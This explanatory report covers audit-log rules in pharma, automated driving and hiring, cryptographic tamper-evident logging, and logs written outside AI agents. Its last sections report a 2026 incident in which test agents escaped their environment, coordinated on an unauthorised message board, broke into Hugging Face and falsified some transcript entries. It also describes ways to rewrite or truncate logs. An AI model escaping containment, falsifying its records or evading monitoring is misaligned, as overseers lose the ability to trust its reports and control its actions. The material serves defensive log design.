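The EU's equivalent is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice, which covers computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider, based on risk, whether to build in an audit trail for relevant changes and deletions, which is less strict than the American rule. But they should also document the reason for a change and review audit trails regularly, neither of which paragraph (e) mentions.

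A draft revision of Annex 11 came out in July 2025, along with a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered both drafts and is now closed. According to GMP Publishing, the revised Annex 11 would strengthen the requirements for audit trails, data integrity and security. Annex 22 would cover how companies select, train, test and monitor models, and how people oversee them.

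The main dispute over Annex 22 is whether companies may use language models at all. Under the draft, they should not use generative AI in critical manufacturing applications, where its outputs are too variable. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, many respondents opposed a categorical ban and preferred a decision based on the risk of each use, and the European Medicines Agency then began to reconsider the restriction and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

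If the agency relaxes the ban, record-keeping will matter more. A fixed model that sorts good tablets from cracked ones should give the same answer if an inspector runs it again on the same image. A language model may give a different answer, so the inspector would depend much more on what the company recorded at the time.

The new texts appear not to be in force yet. IntuitionLabs (2026) found no final Annex 22 as of August, and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* also describes it as a draft. Even a final version would only give makers of human medicines detailed guidance on how to comply with EU legislation. Makers of veterinary medicines, by contrast, have had to follow binding rules since 16 July 2026, including an annex on computerised systems and data integrity, as Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*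 explains.

### Automated driving: who had control?

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals. It has been in force since 2021 in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan but not the United States.

Each car with such a system needs a data storage system for automated driving. The Regulation defines this by its purpose, which is to establish the interactions between the system and the human driver. It must record at least:

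- when the system switches on or off, and whether the driver switched it off with a button or by steering, braking or accelerating
- each request for the driver to take over, with the reason
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down because the driver hasn't responded
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the car's crash recorder
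- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where one applies, the reason for the event. A reader must also be able to identify the software version that was running. Neither the SEC rule nor the FDA rule expressly requires a record of the software version.

Cars often have another recorder, the event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. Those measurements can show that the car braked too late, but not necessarily whether the driver or the system was responsible for braking. They also aren't available when a driver disputes a speeding fine and there was no crash.

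Suppose a car hits a stationary van. The driver says the system was driving, and the manufacturer says the driver had taken over. The storage system contains these (invented) entries:

```
08:02:31  system activated
08:14:05  driver asked to take over: unplanned event
08:14:09  collision detected
08:14:10  system deactivated: driver steered
```

The driver took over only after the collision. The system was still in control during the four seconds before it, as the Regulation requires while the system waits for the driver. Without the record, the investigator would have to choose between the accounts of a driver who may misremember a frightening moment and a company with a financial interest in the answer. The clock needs to be accurate only to within a second, so when several entries have the same time, the record must show their order.

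The record contains no camera images and no account of what the software had detected, so an investigator would need other data to determine why the system failed to avoid the van. The manufacturer may not have kept that data.

The Regulation requires stored data to be adequately protected against manipulation, such as erasure. The data must also survive a severe crash and remain retrievable if the car loses its main power supply. The storage system must be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, so that a failure doesn't go unnoticed.

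The Regulation leaves retention largely to national law. When the recorder's memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, as long as the recorder still meets national requirements. According to a note in the Regulation, one country settled on 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the deletion of data on changes of control after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Six months is therefore the maximum for an ordinary entry under the German rule, but normally the minimum under the AI Act. The difference is easier to understand for a private car, since its record of when and where someone drove can reveal a good deal about that person's life.

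### Hiring: four years of data

California's Civil Rights Council changed the state's employment discrimination rules to cover automated decision systems, effective 1 October 2025. The rules define these as computational processes that make employment decisions or help a person make them. The CV-screening assistant would therefore count as one in California, even though a recruiter chooses whom to interview.

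Employers must keep applications, personnel records, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years after making the record or taking the personnel action, whichever is later. If an employer learns of a discrimination complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case and any appeals are over. The AI Act has no express rule against routine deletion once a complaint arrives.

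The data covered include the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. This answers a question that Article 12 leaves to judgement. The first ranking was an output even though the recruiter rejected it, so a Californian employer should keep it for four years. The employer must also keep the applications, so an investigator could compare applicant 211's score with the CV it was based on.

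The rules require employers to preserve data, but not to install software that logs every event. If the harness discards a faulty ranking without logging it and requests another, an employer could argue that it never created or received the first one. The rules also do not specifically require employers to protect the data from alteration. An employer might satisfy the retention rule by keeping four years of rankings in a spreadsheet that any recruiter could edit, though the spreadsheet would be poor evidence in court.

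Employers have a reason to keep more records than the minimum. Under the rules, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. An employer that tested its tool and acted on the results will want records that show this.

The responsibility can also extend to vendors. California treats a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, and its definition of an employer includes such agents. An international vendor could therefore have to keep Californian applicants' data for at least four years, while the GDPR requires it to justify every extra month it keeps European applicants' data. Such a vendor would be wise to set a separate retention period for each location.

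### The four rules compared

| Rule | Capture | Integrity | Retention | Examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Listed business records, including orders and communications | Storage that nobody can rewrite, or a trail from which the original can be recreated | Mostly three or six years | Regulators can demand electronic records immediately |
| 21 CFR 11.10 | Date and time of entries, changes and deletions | Secure trail; earlier entries stay visible; system can detect altered records | At least as long as the underlying record | FDA can review and copy the trail |
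| UN Regulation 157 | Listed changes of control, manoeuvres, collisions and failures | Protection against manipulation; data survive a crash | Mostly left to national law | Data readable through a standard interface |
| California hiring rules | No duty to log events automatically | None specified | Four years, or longer after a complaint | No routine review specified |

Article 12 has no equivalent to the integrity requirements in the first three rows, although all three are older than the AI Act. The difference is more likely to come from the kind of dispute the authorities had in mind than from age alone, since the FDA's paragraph dates from 1997 and the driving rule from 2021. A broker, drug maker or car manufacturer may hold the record that proves it was at fault, so its regulator has an obvious reason to worry about alterations. The same is true of a company that sells or uses a high-risk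 AI system, which makes the omission from Article 12 harder to defend.

The older rules protect a narrower range of information. Rule 17a-4 would preserve the agent's order for 500 shares and every later change to it, but perhaps nothing about why the agent placed it.

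## How a log is made tamper-evident

The FDA expects a drug maker's computer system to detect altered records, and UN Regulation 157 requires protection against manipulation, but neither specifies a method. This is difficult because the person with a reason to alter a log may also control the machine that stores it. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and their methods are now efficient enough to apply to every action an AI agent takes.

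A tamper-resistant log is hard to change. An append-only log accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones, like the write-once storage that some brokers use. A tamper-evident log may be easy to change, but a change will show when somebody checks. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. That takes hardware that cannot rewrite, such as a write-once disk or a printer. (Cliff Stoll, they note, once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.)

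The usual threat is someone who gains control of the logging machine and wants to change earlier entries. This could be an intruder, a dishonest employee or the company itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists four things such an attacker might try: editing entries, deleting them, reordering them, and showing different versions of the log to different people. Cryptography can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs.

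### A chain of hashes

A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of data. With SHA-256, a common choice, it is 32 bytes long. The same data always give the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. Computing a hash is fast and requires no secret key.

Storing a hash beside each entry achieves little, since someone who edits the entry can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes each hash depend on everything before it:

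```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || entry(i) )
```

H is the hash function, the two bars join pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. For the travel company's booking agent, a chain of five entries might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

```
1  14:29:58  customer 48213 asks for Lisbon to Oslo         9c41
2  14:30:03  search_flights: success                        e07b
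3  14:30:07  create_reservation: failure, payment declined  52fa
4  14:30:09  message sent: "Your flight has been booked"    b813
5  14:30:12  session ends                                   07de
```

In March, after the customer complains, an administrator changes entry 3 to "success". A reviewer who recomputes the chain from the beginning gets these results:

| Entry | Hash in the log | Recomputed hash | Check |
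|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9c41 | 9c41 | Passes |
| 2 | e07b | e07b | Passes |
| 3 | 52fa | c6d0 | Fails |
| 4 | b813 | 3a95 | Fails |
| 5 | 07de | f12c | Fails |

Entries 4 and 5 are unchanged, but their checks fail because their hashes depend on entry 3. The first failure shows the reviewer where to look. Deleting entry 3, or swapping it with entry 2, would also break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do. The system includes a checking tool that reports the first break and distinguishes a gap in the numbering from an altered entry.

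A more careful administrator would replace the hashes as well. The hash function isn't secret, so the administrator can compute c6d0, 3a95 and f12c just as the reviewer did and write them into the log. Every check then passes. Replacing the hashes in a log of a million entries would take a computer about a minute.

But the last hash has changed from 07de to f12c, and the administrator can't avoid that difference. To catch the change, the company must either prevent the administrator from recomputing the checks or make sure that somebody else has the old hash.

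### Keys that no longer exist

A message authentication code resembles a hash but also depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute it. If the logging machine adds a code to each entry, an outsider can't forge an entry. But the machine needs the key to write its log, so anyone who takes over the machine gets the key too.

The solution is to keep changing the key and destroy the old ones. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the theory behind an idea that they had proposed for audit logs in 1997. In Schneier and Kelsey's version:

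1. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. For each entry, the logging machine computes the next hash in the chain, then uses the current key to compute a code for that hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next key, and permanently erases the current one.

Someone who breaks in after entry 5 finds only the sixth key. Hashing it gives all later keys, but recovering the third would require reversing the hash function. An intruder who alters entry 3 can recompute the hashes for it and the entries after it, but not the codes for entries 3 to 5. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and find the mismatch. This protection of earlier entries is called forward integrity.

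The trusted machine has to check every code, though. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik describe an attack that works if it checks only the last one. The intruder alters entry 3, recomputes the hashes, leaves the old codes alone and adds a sixth entry with a valid code. If a reviewer asks the trusted machine to check only the latest entry, the check will pass. The machine can detect the alteration only if it receives the full log and checks each code in turn.

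Forward integrity also assumes that the logging machine could be trusted at the start. It therefore protects better against an intruder than against a dishonest company, which could copy the first key on the first day and rewrite the log whenever it liked.

### Giving the latest hash to somebody else

Anchoring can also expose tampering by a dishonest company. The travel company sends the latest hash, 07de, to an outside witness, who keeps it and records when it arrived. Those 32 bytes commit the company to every entry up to that point without revealing the bookings. If the company later produces a log whose fifth hash is f12c, the witness can show that it isn't the same log. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only an outside anchor can expose someone with enough access to rewrite the whole chain.

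The witness could be an auditor, a regulator or a business partner. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their logs. If the travel company and an airline did this every hour, neither could rewrite its November entries undetected, because the other's log would contain the old hash.

Some organisations act as witnesses professionally. Under the RFC 3161 standard, a time-stamping authority receives a hash, adds the time, signs the two together and sends back the result. The travel company can store this trusted timestamp itself, since it can't forge the authority's signature. If it rewrote the November log in March, any new timestamp it got would be dated March. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that preserves evidence of agents' work and adds one of these timestamps to the signed record of each session.

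A timestamp would not stop the company from preparing two versions of the log in November, getting both stamped and choosing between them later. Preventing that requires publishing the hash where everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper.

How often a company anchors its log also matters. If it sends a hash every midnight, someone who takes over the machine in the afternoon can still rewrite that morning's entries.

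### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. If the witness has only the latest hash of a million-entry log, proving that entry 3 belongs to the log requires working through every later entry, which is slow and may expose other customers' data.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring hashes together, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries:

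```
               root
           /          \
         A              B
       /   \          /   \
      C     D        E     F
     / \   / \      / \   / \
    1   2 3   4    5   6 7   8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of entry 4 and the hashes C and B. The witness hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get D, combines D with C to get A, and combines A with B. If the result equals the root the witness already has, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it.

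Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, can prove that an entry is among a million others. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 KB with their tree, compared with 800 MB with a classic hash chain.

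A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the witness saved the root, A, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the company supplies B. The witness combines A and B and compares the result with the new root. If somebody had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the two would not match. The proof needs more hashes for some earlier log sizes, such as three entries, but at most 21 for a log of a million.

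The formula for that limit comes from the specification for Certificate Transparency, written by the IETF, the internet standards body. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that tie a website's name to its encryption key. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The specification also requires software to put one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

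Certificate Transparency shows that Merkle trees work on a very large scale, although the first design became expensive. Aas reported in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) that the cloud bill for the original logs at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates, was approaching seven figures a year. Let's Encrypt now runs a newer kind of log, which serves the same sort of tree in the form of ordinary files (*Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*). The first log of this kind costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the web security newsletter publisher Feisty Duck. *Right to History* (2026) applies the Certificate Transparency design to AI agents, logging their actions at the operating-system level.

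These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a company knows nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries beneath it. Auditors don't have to check every root, because a company that tampers regularly is almost certain to fail a random check eventually. They do need to compare what they see with each other, because, as the IETF warns, whoever runs a log can show different versions of it to different people.

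### What an intact log can't prove

A hash chain preserves mistakes just as write-once storage does. If the harness misread the airline's reply and originally wrote "success" in entry 3, the hashes can't show that the entry was false.

They also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent reached the airline without going through the recorder, the booking would leave no entry, and the chain would still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that completeness is not a goal of their design. They suggest that special hardware could eventually let outsiders verify that a company is running an unmodified recorder, which would make the recorder harder to bypass.

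Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends testing completeness separately, by comparing the log in both directions with a record that the agent doesn't write. In Zhao's example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and every email must pass through a mail gateway that keeps its own log. A delivery missing from the agent's log points to an omission, while an email in the agent's log that never reached the gateway may not have been sent. The travel company could make the same comparison with its card processor's records. The comparison wouldn't reveal an event missing from both records.

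Logs are weakest at the end. If the administrator deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if nothing happened after 14:30:07. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. It is realistic because intruders usually most want to remove the entries from just before the break-in. Changing keys doesn't prevent it, since the remaining codes are all valid. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme ends each log with a closing entry, so a missing one reveals truncation, but a log still in use doesn't have one yet. For an ordinary chain, the only way to detect truncation is to compare the chain with a record kept outside the machine, such as a copy of the log or the hash of entry 5.

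Ma and Tsudik propose combining the codes into a single running code and erasing the individual ones. To pass off the first three entries as the whole log, the intruder would need the running code from just after entry 3, which the machine has already overwritten. But a reviewer who wants to check one entry has to check the whole log, and somebody outside also needs the right key to check it.

### Erasing personal data from a chain

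Deleting entry 1 in response to a GDPR erasure request would make the chain fail from the start. The company can avoid this by designing the log so that the chain doesn't depend on the data staying readable.

One way is to store the data separately and put only a hash of them in the chain. The company can then delete the data without changing the chain. A plain hash isn't safe enough, however. Customer numbers have only five digits here, so anyone could hash all 100,000 of them and see which one matches. The harness should therefore add a salt, which is a long random value, before it computes the hash:

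```
value in the chain = H( salt || customer's data )
```

The salt belongs in the same place as the data. Once the company has deleted both, nobody can test a guess.

Another way is to encrypt the entries, chain the encrypted text, and destroy the key when the entries are due for deletion. The encrypted text stays in the log, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can read it. Schneier and Kelsey chained encrypted entries in 1998 so that a reviewer could verify a log without being allowed to read all of it.

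*aiAuthZ* uses parts of both methods. It stores encrypted details beside each entry, but the chain covers only hashes of the content and the system's decisions. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted details, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. A reviewer can still confirm whether the system allowed or refused an action on a particular day.

Destroying a key is easy to get wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But the software computes these keys from a key shared by the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recompute an event's key after it is deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. Their software also computes the batch keys from a single master secret, so by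 the same reasoning the company would have to make sure no one could use that secret to recompute the batch key.

Even after the keys are destroyed, the time of an event and the name of the tool remain readable, and they may be enough to identify someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying the keys satisfies the GDPR depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether anyone can link the remaining details to a person.

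Merkle trees also let a company delete old entries in bulk. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the company can delete a whole branch and keep only the hash at the top. Each branch has a label that shows, for example, whether anyone has marked any of its entries as important. The hash covers this label, so an auditor can confirm that the company deleted only entries it was allowed to delete.

### What two agent systems measured

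*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these techniques. The prototype intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may prohibit customers from logging it. The software chains the events, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 and publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep copies of.

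Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten different positions. This is how often each version of the system detected the tampering:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
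| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event because no later event could expose them. The Merkle trees caught these changes in the test because the software had already stored a hash for each event in the batch. The last row is the most informative. Someone who recomputes all the hashes after an edit has in effect created a second version of the log, and nothing detected that without an anchor. The first three rows therefore mostly show how well the system handles careless attackers.

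The extra work takes very little time. The full system took about 48 microseconds to log each event, compared with about 20 for a plain log, an increase of about 27. The paper describes the 48 microseconds as the increase, but its table lists that figure as the total. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare a batch for the blockchain, though a live system could do this in the background. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. In a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

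Small devices can also keep tamper-evident logs. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle-tree system that processed more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 MB of memory.

Completeness under load is a harder problem. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system in which separate components propose, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. Every step goes into one log. When the actions came one at a time, the log was complete. When several processes wrote to it at once, entries disappeared:

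| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by letting only one process write at a time and forcing each entry onto the disk before the next. That eliminated the losses with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log still skipped damaged lines without warning, so Jing added a separate check to count them.

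These losses are worrying because a hash chain wouldn't necessarily have revealed them. An entry that never reaches the file leaves no broken link. Numbering events before writing them would let a reviewer see the gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* sends all events through a single writer, which should avoid the problem, but its evaluation didn't test for lost entries.

Jing's log also became slower to search as it grew. With 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards cut the time for the newest record to less than a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228. Jing estimates that a system handling a few hundred requests a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two. A company that has to keep its logs for six months would need an index.

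### Does the witness need to be a blockchain?

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain because companies in a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. If the travel company's agent passes a task to an airline's agent and something goes wrong, each company may distrust the other's log and choice of witness. A public blockchain belongs to neither company, and the hash stays there even if one goes out of business.

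Anchoring a log costs little if the company picks the right kind of blockchain. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,900 on the main Ethereum network, but only $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These projections depend on fees and exchange rates. At the lower price, anchoring one event every second from an agent would cost about $720 a year, compared with $10,000 a year for a Certificate Transparency log, although many companies could share one of those.

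Using a blockchain only partly removes the need for an agreement between the two companies. The travel company still has to tell the other company which blockchain account it owns, for instance in a signed document. The blockchain also stores only hashes, so if the travel company loses the events or refuses to hand them over, the hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it. The two companies therefore still need an agreement about access to the evidence.

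Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler methods are enough in many cases. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say a time-stamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when two parties have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test any alternatives against the blockchain, so their measurements show it is affordable but not that it is better.

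An ordinary witness seems good enough for most duties under the AI Act, HIPAA and the securities rules, because both sides already have to accept a regulator or auditor. A cautious company could send the same hash to two unrelated witnesses, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both. The blockchain makes most sense between companies that have never dealt with each other and whose agents start doing business without a contract.

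An ordinary witness also has an advantage over a blockchain when a company stops sending hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a company could delay anchoring to gain time to rewrite recent entries, and that somebody has to watch for this. An auditor who expects a hash at midnight can ask about a missing one in the morning. A company that used a blockchain would have to find someone else to watch for delays.

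## Where the record is made: logs written outside the model

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it is of little use if the system being audited controls the software that writes the log. This problem is more pressing for AI agents than for most software, because an agent can often run commands on the computer that keeps its log.

### One refund, four accounts

Suppose a customer of the travel company cancels an airport transfer and asks for a refund. The company lets its customer service agent issue refunds of up to €500. The agent makes a tool call, the harness sends the request through a gateway, and a payment company makes the refund. The gateway is a separate server that handles all traffic between the agent and the outside world.

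The payment company is slow that afternoon. After five seconds, the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model, which tries again. The model then tells the customer: "I've refunded €180 to your card." The three logs (all invented) look like this:

```
Harness
15:02:04  issue_refund, booking 7731, EUR 180   timeout after 5 s
15:02:12  issue_refund, booking 7731, EUR 180   success

Gateway
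15:02:04  request to payment company            accepted after 6 s
15:02:12  request to payment company            accepted after 1 s

Payment company
15:02:10  refund R-5501  EUR 180  card ending 6620
15:02:13  refund R-5502  EUR 180  card ending 6620
```

The customer has received €360. The model's message fairly summarizes the results it had, one timeout and one success. A more careful model might have warned that the first attempt could have gone through, but no model could have known from the harness's reply whether it had.

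The harness's log includes the failed attempt missing from the summary, but it is also misleading because it shows a timeout for a refund that succeeded a second later. The gateway's log contains the late reply, but only the payment company's log directly records the transfer of money.

| Account | Who writes it | What it contains | What it lacks | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
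| Summary | The model | Whatever the model includes, sometimes with reasons | Anything the model didn't know or left out | Yes, the model chooses every word |
| Harness's log | The software around the model | The customer's request, each tool call and the result that went back to the model | Whatever happened after the harness stopped waiting; actions that bypass the harness | Yes, if it can change the harness or write to its files |
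| Gateway's log | A server that the company's security staff run | Time, destination and reply for each request | The conversation behind the request; actions on the agent's own computer | Only by breaking into the gateway, though it might find a way around it |
| Payment company's log | The payment company | Each refund, with the amount and the card | Which agent acted, and who asked it to | It can add entries by making refunds, but can't edit old ones unless its credentials allow that |

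The payment company's log is the best evidence of what happened to the money, but it is the least useful for establishing who was responsible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that up to four parties can be involved in one action: the one that chooses it (here, the model), the user who requested the task (the customer), the software that holds the credentials (the harness), and the service that receives the request (the payment company). The payment company probably knows only that the request came with the travel company's credentials. As with the nurse's login, its log doesn't show whether the agent or an employee used them.

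How much the gateway can record depends on whether it decrypts the traffic. If it doesn't, its log will contain the time, destination and size of each request, but not the €180 or whether the payment company accepted the request. If it does, as in this example, the log is more useful, but customers' payment details then pass through another system that the company has to protect.

### Matching the entries

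It's easy to match these entries by time and amount because there are only two refunds. That wouldn't work for a company that makes hundreds of refunds an hour, several of them for €180. The harness should therefore create an identifier for each refund, number the attempts, and attach both to every request. If the gateway and the payment company store them too, a simple program can line up the logs:

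| Refund and attempt | Harness | Gateway | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731-A, attempt 1 | Timeout | Accepted | R-5501, €180 |
| 7731-A, attempt 2 | Success | Accepted | R-5502, €180 |

The first row contains a contradiction, so the program can raise an alert that night, before anyone notices that the accounts are out by €180. Some payment services would have prevented the problem, because they treat a second request with the same refund identifier as a repeat and don't pay twice.

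The harness should create the identifier, because a model might copy an old one by mistake or leave it out. If the payment company's log contains a refund without an identifier, the request probably didn't come through the harness, and somebody should find out where it came from. Zhao recommends this kind of two-way comparison for finding events missing from an agent's log.

The comparison can also include the model's summary. A program or a person can check its claim of a €180 refund against the payment company's entries and find that it is wrong by half. The summary is useful as something to check, and it is the only one of the four that shows what the customer was told.

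Comparing logs helps only if they can fail separately. A single break-in could affect both logs if the gateway runs on the same computer as the harness, if one administrator's password opens both, or if the "gateway log" is just a copy of what the harness reported. The payment company's log is the most independent because a separate company keeps it to track its own money.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

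The security principle behind writing logs outside the model is much older than AI agents. NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, includes an option that lets only a small group of privileged users manage the logging system. NIST explains that privileged users who are subject to an audit could make the log less reliable by stopping the logging or changing entries. Another option requires two people to approve a deletion.

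The catalogue also has a control on separation of duties, which divides work so that one person can't abuse a position alone. One of its examples is that the staff who manage access rights shouldn't also manage the audit functions. Otherwise the same person could open an account, misuse it and remove the evidence.

These controls were designed mainly for people, but they are easy to apply to the refund agent. It needs permission to issue refunds, but not to manage the refund log or change its own access rights. NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for tamper-resistant logs with the same aim.

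Some popular agents make this separation difficult. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents that run on a user's own computer, including OpenClaw, the best known. In all four, the software that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the software that processes incoming messages. If such an agent keeps its log as a plain file under the same account, the operating system gives the log no more protection than any other file the account can edit. Someone who took control of the agent through a malicious message could then try to change the log.

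Telling the agent not to touch the log is weak protection. Pirch and colleagues note that these agents keep much of their security guidance in text files that the model reads. Only the model enforces that guidance, and text that the model reads later can override it.

They compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, and the harness, the software that runs the agent, to the core of the operating system. An ordinary user can't normally edit the system's record of who logged in. Similarly, the harness could pass each log entry to a program that runs under a different account and only accepts new entries. That program could then copy the entries to another machine.

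Pirch and colleagues report that many of the weaknesses in the four agents have well-known remedies of this sort. Their study leaves out coding agents and managed services, which tend to run in more tightly controlled environments, so it doesn't show how well those systems protect their logs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the tests measured how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and ran in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off.

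OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to some of its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale falsifications by agents.

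The transcripts correspond to the harness's log in the refund example, so they are direct evidence that an agent can put false entries in such a log. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they couldn't rule it out. Some agents also realised that they could edit or delete log files in their own working environments. They correctly concluded that these files weren't the authoritative record, which OpenAI kept elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent successfully rewriting the authoritative record afterwards.

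Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, had to investigate without knowing whose agents were involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, work out their order, identify the credentials involved, and separate the real damage from decoys.

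Much of that log came from outside Hugging Face, as the company explained in a later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face took them from logs on another company's system, which the agents had used as a base, and matched them with entries from its own platform.

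The agents had administrator rights on that outside system, so they might have been able to alter its logs. This makes the matching entries on Hugging Face's platform especially valuable, because they came from a different source. A false entry on one side would have gone unnoticed only if there were a matching false entry on the other. The comparison can't confirm actions that left no trace on the platform, and the total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

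Hugging Face concluded that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and some operational records about search queries. A list of what an intruder opened is fairly easy to support with log entries, but the claim that the intruder opened nothing else is harder to support because it requires complete logs.

OpenAI had far more detailed records of the agents' work but took longer to notice the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement the next day. It has since acknowledged that earlier signals could have led to a faster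 response.

The two companies seem to have connected their investigations through a shared identifier, credentials that nobody had designed for matching logs. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### What the outside investigators could see

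Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from two sources:

- About 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning. Many of these were millions of tokens long.

The researchers had both the board's messages and the agents' transcripts, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their sample produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they thought the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity.

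The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on the company for the data they requested. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate those. Some of the agents' communication also took place outside the main message board. OpenAI said it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had, but they couldn't check this against an independent copy.

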